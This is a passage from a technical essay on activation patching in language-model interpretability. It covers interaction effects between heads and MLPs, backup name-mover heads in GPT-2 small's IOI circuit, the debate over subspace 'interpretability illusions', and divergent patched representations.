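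The sum can also be too large. Let the output be $m_1 + m_2$, where the second layer copies the first, so both are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Restoring $m_1$ raises the output by 2, because $m_2$ follows it. Restoring $m_2$ raises it by 1. These effects add up to 3 because the copied signal is counted twice, but restoring both layers raises the output by only 2.

Both kinds of gap occur among the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on the Greater-Than task, where Vaidvanathan and colleagues removed MLPs by replacing their outputs with averages. Removing MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, removing MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517, and removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum. For MLPs 0 and 1, the joint loss was 0.286 less than the sum. Earlier researchers had described these MLPs mainly as a chain in which each relies on those before it. That fits the result for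 MLPs 0 and 1, but the larger joint loss for MLPs 1 and 2 suggests that those two are partly redundant.

Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first, and using windows only if single layers seem to have small effects. Patching a window can reveal an effect spread over many layers, but not how much each layer contributes.

### What noising measures beyond denoising

The same kind of gap explains why noising and denoising disagree about a single head. A patch on a head leaves the rest of the residual stream alone, and this carries information past the head to later layers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call everything that goes around the head its bypass. The head and its bypass can each be clean or corrupted, which gives four possible scores:

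| | Head clean | Head corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass clean | $Y(a)$ | $Y(a, M(a'))$ |
| Bypass corrupted | $Y(a', M(a))$ | $Y(a')$ |

Denoising measures the difference between the two scores in the bottom row. Vaidvanathan and colleagues call this the pure indirect effect, because the bypass stays corrupted and only the head's own contribution changes. Noising measures the difference in the top row. Subtracting the denoising effect from the noising effect gives the interaction:

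$$\text{INT} = \big[Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))\big] - \big[Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')\big]$$

$$= Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a')$$

Noising therefore measures the pure indirect effect plus the interaction. The interaction is positive if the head's effect is larger when the rest of the network is clean, and negative if it is smaller. The gap between the clean and corrupted scores, $Y(a) - Y(a')$, is the sum of the head's pure indirect effect, the effect of cleaning only the bypass, and the interaction, which can't be attributed to either alone.

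Epidemiologists are familiar with such cases. Vaidvanathan and colleagues cite a study of a stomach infection in which alcohol appeared to promote infection in younger people and protect older people against it, so no single number for the effect of alcohol would be right for both groups.

Head 9.9, the name mover from the IOI circuit, has one of the largest interactions. With corrupted prompts that used three unrelated names, denoising this head raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than denoising any other head in GPT-2 small did. Noising it lowered the logit difference by only 0.294, which ranked it twelfth among the heads. The interaction is −2.281, nearly as large as the pure effect and opposite in sign.

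Induction head 5.5 shows the reverse. Its effect was 0.020 when denoised and 1.082 when noised, the second largest noising effect of any head. The head helps detect a repeated name, and the corrupted sentence had none, so its clean output was of little use there. All nine duplicate token, previous token and induction heads ranked in the top 26 heads by noising, but only head 5.5 ranked in the top 26 by denoising.

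Vaidvanathan and colleagues also compared the two rankings on other tasks and found they agreed most closely when the clean and corrupted prompts were similar. The rank correlation was 0.989 on subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in a single word, but only 0.517 on Greater-Than, where they differ more.

### When the interaction disappears

The size of the interaction depends on how curved the later computation is. Let $\Psi(z)$ be the final score as a function of the residual stream that the head writes to, and let $z'$ be the stream's value in the corrupted run. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the head's output between the corrupted and clean runs, and $\delta_B$ the change in everything else in the stream. The four scores are then the values of $\Psi$ at the corners of a parallelogram:

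$$\text{INT} = \Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B) - \Psi(z' + \delta_M) - \Psi(z' + \delta_B) + \Psi(z')$$

If $\Psi$ is smooth, this equals $\delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$, where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram. It follows that

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_z \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|$$

with the maximum taken over the same parallelogram. The interaction can be large only if the head changes a lot, the bypass changes a lot and the later computation is strongly curved. These conditions permit a large interaction but do not guarantee one.

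For example, suppose the stream is a single number, with $\Psi(z) = z^2$ and $z' = 0$. The head adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. Denoising the head raises the score from 0 to 1, while noising it lowers the score from 9 to 4. The effects are 1 and 5, so the interaction is 4. The formula gives the same value, since the second derivative is 2 and $1 \times 2 \times 2 = 4$.

The interaction is exactly zero in two cases:

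- the head or its bypass has the same value in both runs;
- the effects of changing the two are additive over the parallelogram, as they are if $\Psi$ is linear there.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues also found very little interaction in transformers built with Tracr, which compiles programs into network weights. Researchers often test interpretability methods on such networks because they know the correct answer. A method that ignores interactions could do well in those tests and still fail on a trained language model.

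Choosing similar prompts makes the interaction smaller, but it can also make patching miss heads. With corrupted sentences that only swapped the two names, noising would have left all four induction heads out of the top 26. Prompts that differ more reveal those heads because their contribution is almost entirely interaction.

### Removing the circuit and removing every head

Interactions also arise between components that a researcher patches together. For two sets of heads $A$ and $B$, the loss from removing both is

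$$\text{loss}(A \cup B) = \text{loss}(A) + \text{loss}(B) + \text{xINT}(A, B)$$

The last term, the cross-interaction, is positive if removing both sets causes a larger loss than the sum of the separate losses, and negative if it causes a smaller one. It also measures how the loss from removing one set changes once the other has been removed.

In the most surprising case, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Removing all the heads lowered the difference less on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few extreme prompts do not explain the average.

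Removing just the 118 heads outside the circuit cost 1.44. Adding the two separate losses predicts a loss of 6.19 for the whole set, so the cross-interaction has to make up the difference:

$$4.75 + 1.44 - 2.52 \approx 3.68$$

Whether the other heads help or harm the task depends on whether the circuit is present. Removing them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is in place, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is gone, because they then push the answer towards the wrong name.

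The effects do not add up inside the circuit either. The noising effects that Vaidvanathan and colleagues list for the 26 heads sum to 5.66, but the joint loss is 4.75. Accounting for the difference exactly would require an interaction term for every pair of heads, every group of three, and so on, or about 67 million terms for 26 heads.

These results are consistent with the site view, since removing a set of heads together is a different intervention from removing each head in turn. But they show that small effects at single sites do not imply a small effect for all the sites together, although researchers often make this inference.

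### Backup heads and other redundant causes

Removing causes one at a time can miss all of them. In a standard philosophical example, called overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing just one would not have saved it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither rock caused the bottle to break.

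*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies the example to neural networks. Two neurons might each be enough to bring a third close to its maximum activation, so a search that removes one neuron at a time would see little change and miss both. Mueller distinguishes this from preemption, in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. Backup heads are a case of preemption, since they take over when the regular heads fail. Preemption is easier to discover because a researcher can remove the components already found and see which others become important, whereas with true overdetermination the search may not find a first component to remove.

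Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Components with similar functions often add to one another's effects, so each still makes a measurable difference. When a researcher removes a component, backup components usually replace only part of its contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that they replace about 70%, which leaves about 30% visible.

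Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well backup works in the IOI circuit. Removing the three name mover heads lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads to the logits rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that this rise preserved the answer, they removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their original outputs, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers and the backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the effects of removing each head separately.

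Gong and colleagues also prove that no score based only on measurements of single components in the intact model can reliably find such heads, because a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed. Their method measures each head's effect twice, with the name movers present and with them removed, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows. This change contains every interaction between the head and the name movers, including those that involve several name movers at once, so the method doesn't need to measure each interaction separately.

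The method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. A researcher must first specify which heads to remove. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, its success rate fell to about 40%, worse than chance.

A patch can change the shared normalisation scale, so some of the backup could have been mere rescaling. Gong and colleagues tested this by repeating the measurement with the scales fixed. About 80% of the backup heads' growth remained, so rescaling accounts for at most a small part of it.

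Part of the compensation comes from head 10.7, a negative name mover. Removing this head usually improves the logit difference by 1.25, but Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that removing it lowers the logit difference by 0.27 once the name movers are gone. The cross-interaction is therefore about 1.52, which is larger than the name movers have with any single backup head. Removing the name movers would lower the logit difference by that much more if head 10.7 had already been removed. The name movers can thus seem unimportant partly because removing them also stops head 10.7 from lowering the logit difference.

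### AND, OR and what the sign leaves open

Heimersheim and Nanda give two example circuits: an AND circuit, where the output needs both components, and an OR circuit, where either is enough. They suggest that AND structures occur in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR structures when components run in parallel, as backup heads do.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third structure, the ADDER, in which contributions sum. The table shows all three structures for components $A$ and $B$ that are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

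| Structure | Effect of denoising $A$ | Effect of noising $A$ | Interaction of $A$ with the rest | Effect of noising both | Cross-interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 1 | +1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The interaction and the cross-interaction have opposite signs because the first measures how much more $A$ matters when $B$ is clean, and the second measures how much more $A$ matters when $B$ has been removed.

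Chen and colleagues use this pattern to sort the connections of a circuit, searching once by noising and once by denoising. Connections they find only by noising belong to AND structures, those they find only by denoising belong to OR structures, and those they find both ways belong to ADDERs. They report that OR structures typically link backup paths for the same function, whereas AND structures often link different functions that are all needed. The two searches must be equally sensitive, because a stricter one will miss some ADDER connections, which then look like AND or OR.

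Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the sign of a single head's interaction is not enough to identify the structure. Wang and colleagues had labelled heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 as backups, and all three have negative interactions. If a negative interaction meant an OR structure, each head should matter more once the name movers are removed. But their cross-interactions with the name movers are at most 0.02 in size, so their effects hardly change. Head 10.2 does behave like a backup: its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31, although its own interaction is only −0.07.

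This is compatible with the growth Gong and colleagues measured. They added up what all eight backup heads write directly to the logits, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced one head at a time with its value from a corrupted prompt and measured the change in the answer.

Positive interactions are just as mixed, since both the induction heads and the negative name movers have them. The S-inhibition heads have negative cross-interactions with all the induction, duplicate token and previous token heads, as expected of a chain in which one head feeds the next. Their cross-interactions with the negative name movers are all positive. For instance, head 10.7 does half as much harm without S-inhibition head 8.6. This interaction is neither an AND nor an OR, because one of the two heads works against the answer.

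No general rule is known for whether removing two parts together has a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) made this comparison for a head and an MLP in three circuits and found no rule that predicted which would be larger. Three circuits are a small sample, but the result is consistent with the variety among the heads of the IOI circuit.

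Multiplying effects along a chain is no more reliable than adding them. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards them, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. Similarly, a head may strongly affect a second head that strongly affects the output, yet have almost no effect on the output. Mueller expects this to be common in networks, except where all the information has to pass through the middle component.

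### Scoring heads as a set

If the effects of single heads do not predict their joint effect, researchers can measure sets of heads directly. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this for Pythia-410M, using prompts that contain 200 symbols, some B and the rest C. Changing the number of Bs changes the model's preference between two answer words, and the aim is to find the heads responsible for that change.

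The method scores each set of heads on removal and recovery. Removal sets the outputs of all the heads in the set to zero and measures how much of the effect disappears. Recovery replaces those outputs with their averages from the other count and measures how close the model's preference comes to its preference with that count. Recovery is measured in both directions. The search starts with one head and repeatedly adds the head that most improves the set's average of the two scores, up to 12 heads. A head that duplicates one already chosen therefore adds little to the score, even if it has a large effect alone.

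The table compares this with choosing the same number of heads by their individual recovery scores. The last two columns give the sum of removal and recovery for the final set, where 2 would be perfect.

| Order of the symbols | Heads | Removal by the jointly scored set | Joint scoring | Individual ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bs first | 1 | 90.6% | 1.88 | 1.87 |
| Cs first | 12 | 65.5% | 1.41 | 1.29 |
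| Alternating | 3 | 91.6% | 1.83 | 1.70 |
| Random | about 7 | 86.6% | 1.69 | 1.52 |

Scoring heads jointly has almost no advantage over ranking them individually when one head is enough, and a moderate advantage otherwise. At least on this task, individual rankings already gave most of the benefit of a good set.

The method still uses individual scores to narrow the search. It first shortlists 192 of the model's 384 heads by their direct contributions to the answer, then reduces these to 48 by testing each head separately. Two heads that have no effect alone but a large effect together could be dropped before the joint scoring begins. Even if both were kept, the search adds only one head at a time, and adding the first of the pair would not improve the score. Searching all pairs would avoid this, but 384 heads form 73,536 pairs, and the number of larger sets grows much faster.

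### Error or information

Vaidvanathan and colleagues accept that a truly modular description of a component has to control for interactions. Reporting only the denoising effect is an inadequate way to do this. It leaves the interaction out, but a ranking by denoising also drops nearly all the heads that detect the repeated name, and the name movers cannot choose the right name without the information those heads provide. A ranking by noising instead underrates head 9.9, a name mover, putting it in twelfth place.

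They therefore recommend reporting the interaction as a finding in its own right. In the IOI circuit, its sign and size are fairly consistent within each functional group of heads, and they reveal dependencies that neither ranking shows. The interaction also helps explain puzzling results, such as Miller and colleagues' finding that faithfulness scores depend on which name comes first in the sentence. Vaidvanathan and colleagues trace most of that difference in scores to cross-interactions.

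Researchers have the strongest grounds for treating interactions as information about organisation when they already know the organisation. Wang and colleagues, for example, had sorted the heads of the IOI circuit into groups by other means, including removing whole groups. Vaidvanathan and colleagues warn that when functions are spread over many components, an interaction may be a mixture of many relationships and hard to interpret. Some interactions also come from the choice of score, as in the example with probabilities, and do not reflect how the network divides its work. A researcher can check for this by changing the score and seeing whether the interaction remains.

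Nor does it help in general to choose a smaller unit. Suppose a researcher splits a head's change $\delta_M$ into two parts, $u$ and $v$, and that the curvature $H$ is constant. When the researcher patches $u$ alone, $v$ becomes part of the bypass, and vice versa. The interactions of the two parts then sum to

$$u^\top H(\delta_B + v) + v^\top H(\delta_B + u) = \text{INT}(M) + 2\,u^\top H v$$

The split keeps the old interaction and adds a new one between the parts. In the example with $z^2$, the head contributed 1 and had an interaction of 4. Splitting it into two halves of 0.5 gives each half an interaction of 2.5, for a total of 5. The extra term can also be negative, or zero if the researcher finds directions that $H$ does not mix. But in a real network the curvature changes from one prompt pair to the next, so directions that work for one pair may not work for another.

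Patching a larger unit hides interactions but does not remove them from the network. Patching the whole IOI circuit as one unit avoids the need to measure how its 26 heads affect one another, but the circuit still has a cross-interaction of −2.52 with the remaining heads. The interaction is certain to vanish only when nothing can bypass the unit, as when a researcher patches the entire residual stream at every position, which succeeds in any network.

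## Whether a finer site comes closer to the mechanism

Splitting a module into smaller units does not remove its interactions, but it might still bring a researcher closer to what the network does in an ordinary run. However, a patch along one direction in a layer can change the answer even if the network does not ordinarily use that direction. In an experiment on the IOI task, patching one direction in an MLP layer changed the output substantially, although patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, did not.

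### One direction in an MLP layer

In the IOI circuit, the MLP of layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal the position of the repeated name, and the name mover heads, which respond to that signal. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from this MLP. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, searched for the position signal in that MLP and in the residual stream just after it. The experiment had four steps:

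1. Take pairs of sentences that differ only in the order of the first two names, such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same sentence with "John and Mary". The right answer is "Mary" in both.
2. Use distributed alignment search to find one direction along which a patch makes the model answer as if the names were in the other order. Here that means answering "John".
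3. Patch along this direction at the last token of new sentences, with names, objects, places and templates that the search did not use.
4. Measure the share of the logit difference that the patch removes. At 0% nothing has changed, above 100% the model on average prefers the wrong name, and below 0% the patch has strengthened the right one.

| Replaced at the last token | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
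|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 hidden activations of the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in those activations | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part of it that cannot | 0% | 0.0% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that can affect the name movers' queries | 127.5% | 63.1% |

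The third and fourth rows show results for two parts of the MLP direction. The MLP's output weights turn 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations have no effect on the output. Part of the direction that the search found lies in those dimensions. Patching only that part necessarily had no effect, but leaving it out of the patch reduced the effect by more than two thirds.

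### How a partial patch can do what a full patch cannot

A layer whose state has two coordinates, $(d, r)$, is enough to reproduce the puzzle. The coordinate $d$ varies with the input, but later steps read only $r$, which is 0 on every prompt. Suppose the state is $(1, 0)$ in the clean run and $(-1, 0)$ in the corrupted run, and let the layer's output be $r$.

A patch along the unit vector $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ keeps the corrupted state, except that its component along $v$ takes the clean value:

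$$(-1, 0) + \big[v \cdot (2, 0)\big]\, v = (-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\,\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

| Copied from the clean run | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| $d$ only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| $r$ only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The component along $v$ | (0, 1) | 1 |

The two runs differ only in $d$, and this difference determines how far the patch moves the state. But the patch moves it along $v$, which points equally towards $d$ and $r$, so half of the difference ends up in $r$. Makelov and colleagues call a direction like $d$ causally disconnected and one like $r$ dormant. The MLP direction was a similar blend, with a disconnected part of length 0.65 and a remainder of length 0.75. The patch made the MLP's output vary strongly along the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, where it had hardly varied before.

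If the researcher's variable is $d$, this patch is fat-handed, because it also sets $r$, an independent cause of the output. The full patch copies $r$ too, but $r$ is 0 in both runs, so copying it changes nothing.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The MLP receives the signal as part of its input, so some direction in its hidden activations will vary with the signal. Its output weights can write to practically any direction in the residual stream, so activating some combination of its neurons would produce the signal. Neither condition requires the MLP to have learned anything about the task. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, the search found a direction with an even stronger effect.

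The same thing happens with facts. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024), the conference version of the paper, tested 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL recalls correctly. For a pair such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the search could find a direction in an MLP along which patching made the model give the other fact's answer. Removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. The paper also proved that each such patch has the same effect at the patched token as a very simple change to the MLP's output weights, of the kind researchers use to edit facts. A successful edit therefore does not show that the layer stored the fact. This could explain why edits also work in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored, as *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found.

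### Whether it is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the result an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and regard these effects as ordinary facts about the geometry of representations. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search.

One of their arguments concerns a small network from the original paper. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden units $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Makelov and colleagues treat the third unit as the genuine carrier of the signal and an equal blend of the first two as an illusory one. Wu and colleagues gave the third unit the test that the MLP direction had failed, which removes the part of a direction that cannot affect the output. The table shows a patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input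 1. The last row is an additional calculation.

| Patch along | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The blend of the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The third unit without its disconnected part | (1, 0.32, 1.16) | 1.8 |
| The same, rescaled to length 1 | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 |

The third unit keeps only 20% of its effect, so by this test the genuine direction is an illusion too. But that figure depends on the vector's length. Removing the disconnected part leaves a vector shorter than 1, and Wu and colleagues patch along this shorter vector. They say rescaling it would make the loss larger, but the last row shows that rescaling restores the whole effect.

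This does not make the test work in the small network, because the blend also passes the rescaled version. The network has a single output number, so only one line in the space of hidden units can affect the output, and the useful parts of both directions lie on it. Without rescaling, the blend keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the genuine unit. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot separate the two directions in this network. The MLP in GPT-2 small has 768 outputs, so the test could go either way there, and the direction in the residual stream passed a similar test.

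Another objection is that the search in the MLP failed. The patch flipped 4.2% of the answers, while GPT-2 small gets about 92% of the sentences right, and Wu and colleagues routinely see much higher rates when a variable is present. They also distrust the logit difference as a measure of success, because a patch that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the logit difference without changing any answer. The example is correct, but the average logit difference in the IOI data is much larger, at about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name. Removing 46.7% of it leaves odds of about 6.5 to 1. Since several heads share the position signal in the IOI circuit, a single component with an effect this large would normally count as important.

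Wu and colleagues have a better case against the experiment on facts, which trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model give the other fact's answer, which many directions could do. The conference version partly supports this point, since it says that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small data set. Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version, whose main text keeps the word "illusion" and does not discuss the reply.

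The 2023 version had already considered the most interesting objection, which is that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel. In the two-coordinate example, the state can also be written as

$$a = (d + r)/\sqrt{2} \qquad b = (d - r)/\sqrt{2}$$

The output is then $(a - b)/\sqrt{2}$. Both variables respond to the input and later steps use both, but $a$ always equals $b$ in ordinary runs, so their effects cancel. On this reading, patching along $v$ changes $a$ alone and so reveals a cause that the full patch hides. Wu and colleagues point out that a network can copy its input in more than one way, as in $x - x + x$, and they would treat a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure.

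Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation against which to call another one illusory. They give several reasons for preferring the simpler reading, in which the MLP plays no part:

- strong signals that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common;
- the circuits that researchers have found use few components, whereas this reading would give a role to every MLP that lies between two communicating components;
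- the effect also appears with random weights.

The evidence from random weights is the most persuasive of these. Whenever a layer has a disconnected direction and a dormant one, their sum and difference form a cancelling pair regardless of training, so finding such a pair gives no evidence about what the layer learned.

The two sides disagree more about the word "illusion" than about GPT-2 small. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching flipped about 70% of answers in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. Patching along the MLP direction does change the output, as the site view requires. But on either side's account, it would be wrong to treat that direction as part of the normal mechanism, and patching the whole layer would have given the better answer.

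### States that the network never produces

The state $(0, 1)$ appears in neither run. Partial patches can produce such states because they take some coordinates from one run and the rest from another, and those values may never occur together. Grant and colleagues call the results divergent representations, and use a disc of radius 1 to show how easily they arise. The points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on the disc's edge, but combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre.

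They also prove more generally that exchanging coordinates between states in a set always gives another state in the set only if the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take separately. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes have this property. Whether a patch creates a new state therefore depends on the choice of coordinates as well as the network. In the example with $d$ and $r$, the ordinary states are $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, and exchanging $d$ or $r$ always gives one of these two, whereas exchanging $a$ without $b$ can give a state that is neither.

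To find out how often divergence happens in practice, Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. Another replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The third is a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the Earth Mover's Distance, roughly the smallest average distance that one set of points must move to match another. With all three methods, the altered activations were farther from natural ones than natural activations were from each other. Grant and colleagues do not think this invalidates the methods, since a divergent state may be harmless.

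A change that later computation ignores is harmless to a claim about the output. A shift in $d$ is one example. Another is an unusually large positive value in a variable when later layers use only its sign. But a change that leaves the final answer the same may still alter the layers in between, which matters for claims about those layers.

A divergent state can do harm by activating a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues built a small network that feeds a state of four numbers into three hidden units. The score is the sum of the units, and a positive score means class A. A researcher tries to change a state from class B to class A by adding the average difference between the classes, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

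| State | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First class B state after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Second class B state after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both altered states count as class A, so the experiment looks like a success. But in the first, the whole score comes from the third unit, which is never active for a real member of class A. Moving that state to the nearest mixture of the two natural class A states reduces the score to 0, and the answer no longer changes.

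The damage may also appear only in some contexts, so tests in other contexts can miss it. Grant and colleagues extended this network with a third possible answer, C, and a number representing the context. If that number is below 0.75, the first altered state gives A, as intended. If it is 0.9, the same state gives C, although no unpatched state would give C at that value.

Their remedy adds a second aim to the search. Suppose a patch should give one variable a new value and leave the others alone. The researcher averages the natural activations that already have this combination of values, and calls the average $h_{\text{CL}}$. The search then adjusts its directions so that the patched activation $\hat{h}$ comes close to that average as well as producing the right answer:

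$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{behaviour}} + \epsilon\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\|^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}})\right)$$

In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of $\epsilon$ reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the patches. Grant and colleagues then tried a modified version of the new term without the behavioural aim, on synthetic data with ten classes and two features that matter. The divergence along those features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions also worked better on classes left out of the search. Across these tests, lower divergence in training was associated with higher accuracy on the new classes.

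The first version would help if applied to $d$ and $r$. The natural state with the intended value is $(1, 0)$. A patch along $d$ reaches it exactly, while the patch along $v$ misses it by 1.41. The researcher would see that a patch that keeps the network in a normal state has no effect on the output. The modified version would not detect the problem in this example, because it compares the two activations only along the chosen direction, and they agree along $v$. Grant and colleagues warn that less divergence lowers the risk of activating a hidden pathway but does not eliminate it, and they have no general method for telling harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

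### Whether coarse patches escape the problem

Patching a whole module may not avoid the difficulty. The patch installs a vector that the network computed, but the rest of the network still comes from the other run. If we treat each module's output as a single coordinate of a larger state, the theorem about exchanging coordinates applies to modules too, though Grant and colleagues do not make this argument.

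Suppose two heads always give the same output, 1 in the clean run and −1 in the corrupted run. Patching the first head's clean output into the corrupted run gives $(1, -1)$, a combination that never occurs in ordinary runs, although each output does. A later neuron that computes $\max(0, h_1 - h_2 - 1)$ outputs 0 in both ordinary runs and 1 after the patch. The idealised name mover head that read "John" was a similar case, since its attention and its values came from different sentences.

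A patch is certain to avoid new combinations of activations only if it replaces everything the later layers depend on, such as the entire residual stream at every position. That patch is uninformative because it succeeds in any network, so every informative patch carries some risk of creating an unnatural state. Choosing prompts that differ in only one respect reduces the risk because more of the two runs is identical.

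One advantage of coarse patches is that they can create a mismatch in fewer places. When the researcher replaces all the hidden activations of an MLP, the output weights receive a vector that they also receive in ordinary use, so a mismatch can arise only where the residual stream adds the MLP's output to everything else. A patch along one direction can also create a mismatch inside the MLP.

A null result from a coarse patch can still be misleading. If one head in a layer raised the right answer's score by 1 and another lowered it by 1, patching the whole layer would show no effect, and the IOI circuit contains heads that lower the right answer's score. Unlike the cancelling pair in the MLP, each of these heads has its own weights, and a researcher can observe both writing to the residual stream in an ordinary run, whereas the layer 8 MLP writes very little about name position in such a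 run.

### Neurons, directions or learned features

A researcher who decides to look inside a module has to choose among several kinds of fine variable.

An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, which gives neurons a role in the computation that arbitrary combinations of them lack. A search over 3,072 neurons also has far fewer chances to find a misleading candidate than a search over all directions in a 3,072-dimensional space, and in the two-coordinate example neither $d$ nor $r$ could produce the false result alone. However, a variable may be spread over many neurons, as in the small network where $p$ and $q$ lay along rotated axes. A neat description of a neuron also doesn't establish what the neuron does. Wu and colleagues cite a study of GPT-2 XL in which neurons whose activity closely tracked a concept had little or no effect on tasks that use it. Hu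 and colleagues report that in some image networks, a unit's selectivity did not predict well how much it mattered for performance.

A direction can capture a variable that is spread over many neurons. For example, patching a single direction in the residual stream flipped 74.8% of the answers, more than patching the whole stream did. But a search can choose from infinitely many directions and is optimized to change the answer, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the search has found what the network uses. The number of candidate directions matters more here than the size of the site. When Makelov and colleagues let the search use 100 directions in the MLP instead of one, the false effect was only slightly stronger.

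Learned features seem to offer a compromise, since a sparse autoencoder learns a limited list of directions without any reward for changing the answer. Its list is not unique, however. Hu and colleagues, who cite earlier work on sparse autoencoders, conclude that the features leave the mechanism underdetermined. A toy case shows what this means for patching. Suppose a layer has only three states, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Two lists of features can both reconstruct them perfectly:

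| State | Active features, list of two | Active features, list of three |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | "horizontal" | "horizontal" |
| (0, 1) | "vertical" | "vertical" |
| (1, 1) | "horizontal" and "vertical" | "diagonal" |

The list of three is longer but needs only one active feature at a time. Removing "horizontal" from the state $(1, 1)$ gives $(0, 1)$ with the list of two, but changes nothing with the list of three, because "horizontal" is not active there. The patches have different effects even though the network is the same and both lists use the same name and direction for "horizontal". A claim about a learned feature therefore has to name the autoencoder the feature came from. Grant and colleagues' measurements also show that a reconstruction is itself an altered activation, so replacing an activation with its reconstruction can change the output before anyone patches a feature.

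None of the three is the natural unit everywhere. For MLPs, neurons are a sensible starting point because they require no fitting. Unlike MLPs, the residual stream has no step that acts on each coordinate separately, apart from the learned scales in normalisation. There is therefore less reason to expect its single coordinates to mean anything, and directions are the more reasonable choice.

### What would show that a finer variable is the better one

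Makelov and colleagues found the residual stream direction and the MLP direction with the same search, using the same sentences and the same aim. They could tell the two apart only because they collected evidence beyond the change in the model's answer.

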